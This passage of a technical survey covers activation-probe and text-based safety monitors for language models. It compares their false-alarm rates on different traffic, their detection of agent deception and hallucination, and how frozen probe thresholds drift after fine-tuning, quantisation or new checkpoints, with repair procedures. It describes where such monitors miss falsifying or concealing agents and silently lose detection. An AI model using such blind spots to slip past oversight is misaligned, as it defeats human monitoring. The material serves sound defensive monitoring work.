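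| Harmless prompts | Selected probe | EMA probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short, about security | 6.7% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Several turns, about security | 11.5% | 75.4% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Very long, ordinary | 1.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The two Gemini models received only the text as input. All four monitors raised far more false alarms on security questions than on ordinary prompts. The EMA probe flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

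The rates for ordinary prompts are more precise than the others because they come from 33,132 short prompts and 812 long ones. The security rates in the table are consistent with test sets of only about 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. If those sizes are right, the selected probe's 11.5% represents seven false alarms in 61 conversations, and the true rate could be between about 5% and 22%. The conversations are also synthetic, so the rate for real security discussions could differ.

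An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate for other traffic by weighting each rate by its share of harmless prompts:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k q_k \cdot \text{FPR}_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of type $k$. For a general assistant where 1% of harmless prompts are short security questions and the rest are short and ordinary, the selected probe's rate would be about 0.76%. People who ask about security would then send 1% of the harmless prompts but receive 9% of the false alarms. On a training site for security staff, where half the prompts are security questions, the rate would be about 3.7% with the same probe and threshold.

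The clinic would face the same problem with answers that mention a drug without giving a dose. If its test set consists mostly of answers about opening hours and appointments, the measured false-alarm rate will look good but be a poor guide to the answers the nurse will see in the queue.

### Flag rates on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports rates for a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. Anthropic ran the system in the background without blocking anything. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate text classifier. The system then combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05% of queries.

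Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal. If the probe had been used alone to block exchanges at that threshold, it would have refused 5.5% of all traffic, which no provider would accept. The 0.05% is the refusal rate of the combined system and shouldn't count as the probe's own false-alarm rate. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the system's false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, but the paper's flag rates don't show how many of the refused queries were dangerous.

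The paper contrasts 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the study of the earlier system. The two figures have different units. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. The newer paper also measured several systems on production traffic, which allows a fairer comparison:

| System | Refusal rate | Compute, relative to the older design |
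|---|---|---|
| Older design, two text classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One text classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By these figures, the system with the probe refused somewhat more queries than the two newer systems without one. Its main advantage was that it used about an eighth as much compute as the text cascade.

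The same table provides a rare check of thresholds set on public data against production traffic. Anthropic had set the older design and the single text classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, respectively. WildChat predicted the order of magnitude, but the text classifier's rate was less than half the target. An operator whose users ask about sensitive subjects more often than WildChat's users do could see a rate above the target.

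None of the false-alarm rates in this section shows how well a monitor holds up against people who deliberately try to evade it.

### Deception and hallucination

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on strategic deception as evidence that linear probes can reliably detect deception across varied datasets. Operators would still need to know the false-alarm rate on the traffic they monitor, and recent results for agents are less encouraging.

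In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the trajectories with falsification. That share fell to 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 36% at the 2% false-alarm rate.

An operator who reviews whole tasks would see a higher false-alarm rate than these per-turn rates. If every harmless task had 20 turns and errors were independent, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag 18% of harmless tasks, close to the 19% of deceptive tasks it caught. The real per-task rate is probably lower, because errors in the same task tend to occur together.

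The agent in this test was Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't read, so the researchers replayed its trajectories through the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text as GLM-4.7-Flash processed it, and did not measure Gemini's internal state. An operator could monitor a closed model in the same way, but would have to run a second model over all its text.

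Hallucination detection is usually evaluated on units smaller than a response. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to score every token but evaluates them on entities, such as names. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

With this measure, a high score on a word outside any entity doesn't count as a false alarm. A monitor that stops generation at any high-scoring token would still stop there, so its operator has to find the entities first or measure false alarms on all tokens. The researchers also label an entity as hallucinated if annotation turned up too little information to support it. Flagging a correct name that nobody could verify therefore counts as a correct detection, although a user would see it as a false alarm.

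If a probe wrongly flagged 5% of correct entities and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of answers with 30 correct entities. That rate may be fine for underlining doubtful names in a draft, but not for blocking the answer.

### Monitors that read text

A model computes its activations from the text it reads and writes. With $O$ for that text and $A = f(O)$ for the activation, Gao points out that any rule $h$ based on the activation is also a rule based on the text:

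$$h(A) = h(f(O))$$

A perfect text monitor could therefore match any probe if given the monitored model's full context. Real text monitors are limited by their size and training, so whether activations help depends on which text monitor the operator would use instead.

At the 5% budget, Gao's text monitor caught 38% of high-stakes inputs and the joint monitor caught 64%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 to 43 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the thresholds, since the text monitor raised one false alarm and the joint monitor raised two. The text monitor was also weak because it used only word features. At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Activations alone did 2 points worse than text alone at that budget.

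The evidence is better for refusals. The text monitor caught 61% with 4.7% false alarms, while the joint monitor caught 72% with 2.4%. The baseline was also stronger here, because the text monitor included three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On requests that weren't in the training data, the joint monitor's gain was 8 points.

On AgentDojo, adding activations to a similar text monitor did not improve it. At the 10% budget, the joint monitor and the text monitor made the same decision on every case with a harmful attempt. The joint monitor had also done no better on Gao's earlier development data, with an AUROC of 0.888 compared with 0.902 for the text monitor. A probe might still be preferable if it uses less compute. Capturing the activations added less than 0.1% to the time of a forward pass with eight requests at once, while the text monitor needed the separate Qwen model.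 Gao didn't compare the monitors at equal compute.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the best text monitor, a large language model, caught 55% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 43% for the best probe. The probe used about a millionth of the compute of the text monitors whose performance it matched. Training the probes on some examples from the target datasets raised their AUROC above that of the best prompted model. The text classifiers didn't get the same extra training, so this comparison favours the probes.

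*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short cyberattacks. Flash raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts (0.3% against 0.7%), but the probe raised fewer on security questions (6.7% against 14.1%). The probe would raise fewer false alarms overall only if more than about 5% of harmless prompts were security questions.

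However, the Anthropic results don't favour probes on expert questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe set to flag 0.1% of WildChat stopped nearly as many attacks as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes matched small text classifiers, but their harmless test prompts included many edge cases. They expect much lower false-alarm rates on typical traffic, so their results are more useful for ranking monitors than for predicting an operator's workload.

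Combining the two kinds of monitor often works better than using either alone. In the Anthropic tests, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's and text classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either monitor did alone at the same refusal rate on WildChat, although the researchers tuned the weights on the test set.

### Monitors that read output confidence

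An operator can also detect doubtful answers without a probe, using the probabilities the model gives the tokens it writes. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with probes on 500 trivia questions and seven open-weight models. The paper's confidence score multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens and adjusts for length.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
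|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but its table gives 0.101. The table gives the probes an advantage by using the best of five token positions for each one. However, the probes had few training examples, and larger training sets might narrow the gap.

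Roy and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but neither method looks good enough if false alarms must be rare. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the method with an AUROC of 0.761 would catch about 9% of wrong answers at a 1% false-positive rate, and the one with 0.660 would catch about 4%.

Unlike a confidence score, a probe can run before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues see this as the main use for probes, for example to trigger a search for sources before the model answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC before the model began writing was 0.630, so an operator would either miss most wrong answers or trigger many unnecessary searches. An unnecessary search is a much smaller problem than a wrongly blocked answer, so a high false-alarm rate may be acceptable for this use.

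In the physics test by Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, a probe did slightly better than a classifier based on the entropy of the output, so confidence is not always the better signal. For hallucinations, an operator can test both on the same labelled answers, since the model computes the token probabilities anyway. For most other concepts, confidence can't replace a probe, because the clinic's model can assign equally high probabilities to its tokens whether it is giving a dose or the opening hours.

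## What happens to a threshold when the model is updated

Suppose the clinic sets its threshold in spring and changes its model in autumn. It might install the developer's next release, fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own answers, or quantise it (store the weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware). The old probe usually still runs without an error, because the activations have the same length as before. But it was trained on the old model's activations, so the same answer may now get a different score.

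### A shift that AUROC can't detect

In the bell-curve example, the clinic's threshold had a 1% false-alarm rate and caught 57% of the answers with doses. Suppose an update adds the same amount to every answer's score. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but a different share of answers now exceeds the old threshold.

| Change in every score | AUROC | FPR | TPR | False alarms per 100,000 answers |
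|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.96 | 0.24% | 37% | 240 |
| None | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% | 1,000 |
| +0.5 | 0.96 | 3.4% | 75% | 3,390 |

The nurse will soon notice the upward shift, because the queue more than triples. The downward shift is more dangerous, because nobody complains about a shorter queue and 20 more of every 100 doses reach patients without review.

An update can also weaken the signal itself. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used artificial scores to compare this problem with a shift in the scores. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Because the scores were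 artificial, these results don't establish how often real updates cause either problem.

### Eighteen tests with a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on real updates. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same prompts through the model's successor. The probe, layer, threshold and scaling all stayed the same. Their measure is the ratio

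$$r = \frac{\text{FPR after the update}}{\text{FPR before the update}}$$

They count a test case as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles ($r \ge 2$) or falls to half or less ($r \le 0.5$). The 18 cases cover 16 updates of open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each case, they trained five probes and split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it. The table gives the averages. "Instruct" models have had further training as chat assistants. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) and DPO (direct preference optimisation) are stages of that training.

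| Phase | Update | Data | FPR ratio | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | 0.916 | 0.921 |
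| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% | 79.8% | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 1 | OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
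| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.17 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B to its SFT version | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
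| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, DPO to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cases in the first phase. In the second phase it doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by more than half in 1. The largest rise was for Mistral on Aegis 2.0, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is the mean of the ratios from the 1,000 splits, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) At that rate the clinic's nurse would get about 15,000 false alarms per 100,000 answers instead of 1,000. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

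In all ten cases where false alarms doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 instead halved the share caught, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in both Mistral updates, so checking it would have revealed neither this drop nor the large rise in false alarms after the other update.

Four of the ten increases are less certain than they appear in the table, because their ranges across the 1,000 splits include ratios below 2. These are the two Llama-3 base-to-Instruct cases, the Llama-3.1 base-to-Instruct case, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1. Shire and Kim also chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after they had the first scores. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts misses its target somewhat even before an update. When Shire and Kim allowed for this, only Mistral and Gemma among the seven Aegis updates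 had clearly moved further from the 1% target.

With a 5% target, the false-alarm rate doubled in only five of the 18 cases and halved in one. The same shift produces a smaller ratio when the target is looser. In the bell-curve example, adding 0.5 to every score multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 5% rate by about 2.5, to 12.6%. But the looser target doesn't protect the nurse from extra false alarms. The clinic would get 7.6 more per 100 harmless answers with the 5% target, compared with 2.4 more with the 1% target.

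A model update can increase false alarms more on harmless prompts with alarming words than on ordinary ones. The XSTest prompt set includes 250 safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" After the first Mistral update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48.0% of them, up from 5.3%. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe XSTest prompts. An operator who rechecked only ordinary traffic after that update would have missed the larger increase.

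### What the tests imply for per-token scores

The table doesn't establish that turning a base model into an assistant is riskier than updating an assistant, because the two phases differ in too many other ways. In the first, every update started from a base model, both models received the raw prompt, and the probe averaged over all its tokens. In the second, the instruct models received each prompt inside their own chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking), and the probe averaged over only the user's message. The first phase used mostly Aegis prompts and the second only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim chose the updates in advance only for the second phase.

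In both doublings in the second phase, the text around the prompt changed along with the weights, so the new format may have caused part of the increase. Llama-3.1 adds a default system message, and OLMo-2's SFT version uses a chat template, whereas its base model read raw text.

All these probes averaged activations over many tokens, so the results are only indirect evidence about per-token scores. For a linear probe, averaging the activations is equivalent to averaging the token scores, so the tests show only how far the average score moved. Individual token scores can move by very different amounts. If an update adds 3 to the raw score of every comma and full stop and changes no other scores, the average for a 100-token answer with ten of these marks rises by only 0.3, but the maximum could rise by almost 3. An operator whose monitor uses the highest-scoring token or window has to test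 that rule separately.

A side experiment confirms that the position matters. When Shire and Kim trained the second-phase probes on the last token of the templated prompt instead, none of the nine false-alarm rates doubled, and three fell by at least half. The Llama update that had multiplied false alarms by 2.3 now halved them. Shire and Kim also selected the layers again, so the position may not explain the whole reversal. The probes were scoring prompts, which stay the same after an update, while the clinic monitors answers, which the new model will write differently.

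### Estimating the new false-alarm rate

A shift alone doesn't explain most of the large changes. Updates also stretched or narrowed the spread of harmless scores, which matters for a threshold far out in the tail. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes both changes into account. With $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ for those after it, the model converts each old score $x$ to

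$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold.

In an invented example, harmless answers have a mean raw score of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 0.65. After the update, the mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 2.4. If the update only shifts and rescales the scores, an old score of −0.96 becomes $-3 + 3.04 \times 1.2 = 0.65$, so harmless answers that used to score above about −0.96 should now raise an alarm. If 10 of 1,000 old scores were above 0.65 and 70 were above −0.96, false alarms should increase sevenfold.

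The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured ratio in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase (90.5%). This percentage overstates the model's accuracy, because the ratio barely changed in 41 of the 63 combinations, and a guess of "no change" would have been right for all of those. Of the 22 where the ratio did change, the model was within the factor for 17, compared with 9 for a version that used only the shift in the mean. Because the model takes its new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it reproduces, it can explain a change that has already been measured but can't forecast one.

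For use after an update, Shire and Kim propose an estimated-rate check. The operator scores stored harmless prompts with the new model and compares the tails of two bell curves at the old threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. They average this ratio over the five probes. In the invented example, the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean and is 1.52 above the new one. The tails are 1.0% and 6.4%, so $G$ is about 6.4. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

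They tested it on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, with separate prompts for the estimate and for the measured rate.

| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

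The AUROC rule gives a warning if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update, so it also reacts to changes that don't affect scores near the threshold.

Counting alarms on the stored prompts worked about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. The estimate is more useful when the operator has few prompts. With 200 harmless prompts and a 1% target, only about two should exceed the threshold, so the count is very noisy. The estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200 scores, and at that sample size it ranked damaged cases better than the count did.

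For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate flagged on average only one of the roughly three damaged layers. It also uses only harmless prompts, so it does not directly measure how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches.

### Fine-tuning and loss of ranking

The 18 updates barely changed the ranking, but some updates change it more. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them after quantisation and several kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA, the most common low-compute method of fine-tuning, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The operator can load these matrices separately or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains them on a quantised model.

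Duan judged the probes mainly by AUROC, and the AUROC rule above is based on that evaluation. Each of the 2,520 test cases combines a model, a probe's target, an update, a layer and a random seed.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
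| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results also depended on what the probe was trained to detect. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes trained on safe and unsafe requests from XSTest. The 2,520 cases come from two models and a few fine-tuned versions of each, so they are far from independent.

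By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 cases in Shire and Kim's table is stale, not even the one where false alarms rose fifteenfold. Duan also recorded the true-positive rate (TPR) at 1% false alarms, but that rate applies only if the threshold still gives 1% false alarms. It is still useful for showing how detection changes at a fixed false-alarm rate. For probes that detect high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median TPR at 1% false alarms fell by almost 12 percentage points. In such a case, the clinic could restore its false-alarm rate and still catch fewer doses than before.

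Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 10 across layers. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the factor was about 1.6. The error was largest after the shortest run for every dataset, so a short fine-tune is not a reason to skip the check. However, each result comes from one training run, and the training conversations in a third dataset contained some of the test prompts.

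Shire and Kim's fine-tunes changed AUROC much less than Duan's did, with a median loss of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. They can't explain the difference. Token position may be one reason, since Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt. In a check of 12 cases, probes that read the response lost more AUROC than probes that read the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030), so monitors that score answers as the model writes them may lose more too.

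Most of the signal the old probes lost was still present in the updated models, but in a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### Quantisation, pruning and new checkpoints

Duan's results suggest that quantisation is safe, and tests of *ProbeX*, an open-source tool that runs a frozen probe on a live server, support this. Its developers found that an 8-bit format and two common 4-bit methods left their probes intact on Llama and Qwen models. Only crude rounding to 4 bits did serious damage, reducing a privacy probe's AUROC by 0.23 at one layer. Comparing the old probe's direction with a new difference of means identified every broken case without new labels. But the developers tested this check on the same 53 cases that had led them to it.

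Varshney found that 4-bit quantisation rotated the refusal direction of a small Qwen model. The old and new directions had a cosine of 0.965, while two estimates within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, so sampling noise doesn't explain the rotation. Quantising to 8 bits caused no detectable rotation.

A probe can still work after an update rotates the direction it reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied probes from four base models to their instruct versions and to distilled reasoning models, made by training the base models further on a stronger model's output. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the distilled models, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of their class separation (the cosine of the angle),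 but they kept 88% to 98%.

Tsatsos concludes that operators can reuse such probes. The evidence supports this well for ranking in these model families. But the probes ran at their default threshold, which isn't set to give a particular false-alarm rate. In a second test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The quantisation results also mostly concern ranking. Varshney notes that some quantisers add a constant offset to each channel, which could shift the scores without changing AUROC. None of these studies measured the false-alarm rate of a frozen threshold on a quantised model, so an operator should still count alarms after quantising.

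There is less evidence on pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after researchers pruned two of every four weights. According to the submission, a probe can also keep its AUROC while the pruned model stops refusing harmful requests. The monitor may then be the only protection left, and its detection rate would be lower than before.

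*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for truth had lower error on the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, for any number of training labels. *The Base Case*, another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, tested frozen probes with a 5% threshold on OLMo-3 and Apertus. The ranking held but the false-alarm rate drifted, and it drifted less when the updated model was already post-trained than when it was a base model. The smaller drift matches the last four rows of Shire and Kim's table, where the ratio stayed between 0.78 and 1.06. However, smaller drift can't be relied on for post-trained models, because of the Mistral-Instruct update.

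### Which repairs restore the false-alarm rate

Shire and Kim used the nine cases from the first phase to compare repairs that need no new labels. A perfect repair would bring the false-alarm rate to 1.00 times the target.

| Repair | Texts used | False-alarm rate relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Re-set the threshold | New harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
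| Keep the threshold's rank in traffic | Unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Re-standardise | Original training prompts, half harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Re-standardise | Unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Realign with ridge regression | Stored harmless prompts | Off by more than 1.5 times in 9 of 9 |
| Realign with a rotation | Stored harmless prompts | Off by more than 1.5 times in 6 of 9 |

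Recomputing the threshold worked best and is the simplest repair. The operator runs the stored prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. This requires the prompts themselves, because their old scores are useless for this purpose, and the prompts have to resemble the traffic the monitor will handle. The operator must also protect the stored set from tampering, because only about ten of its 1,000 scores determine the threshold.

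The ranges in the table are averages over many splits. An operator who re-sets the threshold once, on 1,000 prompts, will typically get a false-alarm rate about 0.3 percentage points above or below a 1% target. Gao's 95% confidence rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of about the tenth, to guard against a rate above the target.

A new threshold can't restore detection lost in the update. On Mistral, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful Aegis prompts, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% of harmful WildGuardMix prompts, down from 71.3%. In the other cases, it caught about as many as before, or more.

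Keeping the threshold's rank means setting the new threshold so that it flags the same share of traffic as the old one did. This works only if the concept stays equally common. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, they took up most of the allowed alarms. The new threshold was so high that the false-alarm rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on Aegis.

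Before computing its score, the probe subtracts a mean from each entry of the activation and divides by a standard deviation. Re-standardising repairs the probe by estimating both again on the new model, using reference texts that need the same mix as the training texts. Suppose one entry averages 0 for harmless texts and 4 for harmful ones. On a balanced set the mean is 2, so a typical harmless text gets −2 after subtraction. On traffic with 1% harmful texts the mean is 0.04, and the same text gets −0.04. If the probe gives that entry a positive weight, almost every harmless text moves towards the threshold. Re-standardising on live traffic was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cases.

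Realignment leaves the probe alone and converts the new activations into the old coordinates. The operator runs the same texts through both models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ onto the old one. The monitor then computes

$$s = \langle w, A h' \rangle + b$$

Duan reports that realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. Typical results exceeded this low standard. For probes of personal information, realignment restored AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

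In Shire and Kim's tests, the ranking needed little repair, and realignment usually left the false-alarm rate off target. Both results can be right, because a realignment matrix can fit most activations well enough to restore the ranking and still misplace the highest 1% of scores. An operator whose probe has lost AUROC could realign it, then reset the threshold using the realigned scores.

### A procedure for each update

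For the clinic, these findings suggest the following steps.

1. **Store the test material before the update.** Keep the text of at least 1,000 harmless answers with the questions that led to them, a separate set of hard negatives such as answers that mention a drug without a dose, and some answers with doses. Record the model version, chat template, number format and layer.

2. **Treat every change as a reason to test.** That includes a new template or quantisation. If there are many monitors to check, start with those on fine-tuned models.

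3. **Run the complete monitor with the old threshold.** Use the real serving software and the real aggregation rule, and count alarms per answer. Caching needs particular care. *ProbeX* found that when the server reuses a stored prompt, it recomputes only the last token, and monitors of earlier tokens missed 94.4% of them on a workload with shared openings.

4. **Generate new answers too.** The stored answers show whether the scores have moved, but the new model may word its answers differently. Run the stored questions through it and have someone label the high-scoring answers. A monitor still on its 1% target would flag between 4 and 17 of 1,000 new harmless answers about 95% of the time, so 30 alarms would be a clear warning and 5 would not.

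5. **Check the answers with doses.** If AUROC is unchanged, a new threshold is probably enough. If it has fallen, realign or retrain the probe first. Plotting the new scores against the old ones helps to separate a shift, where all points move by the same amount, from a weaker signal.

6. **Re-set the threshold and test it on other answers.** Use harmless answers from the new model, and keep some back to measure the resulting false-alarm rate. Check the hard negatives separately. If the gate acts on calibrated probabilities, refit the calibration as well.

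7. **Compare the flag rate before and after release.** If the rate rises from about 1% to 3%, either false alarms have increased or the model is giving far more doses, and the nurse can find out which by reading a sample of the flagged answers.
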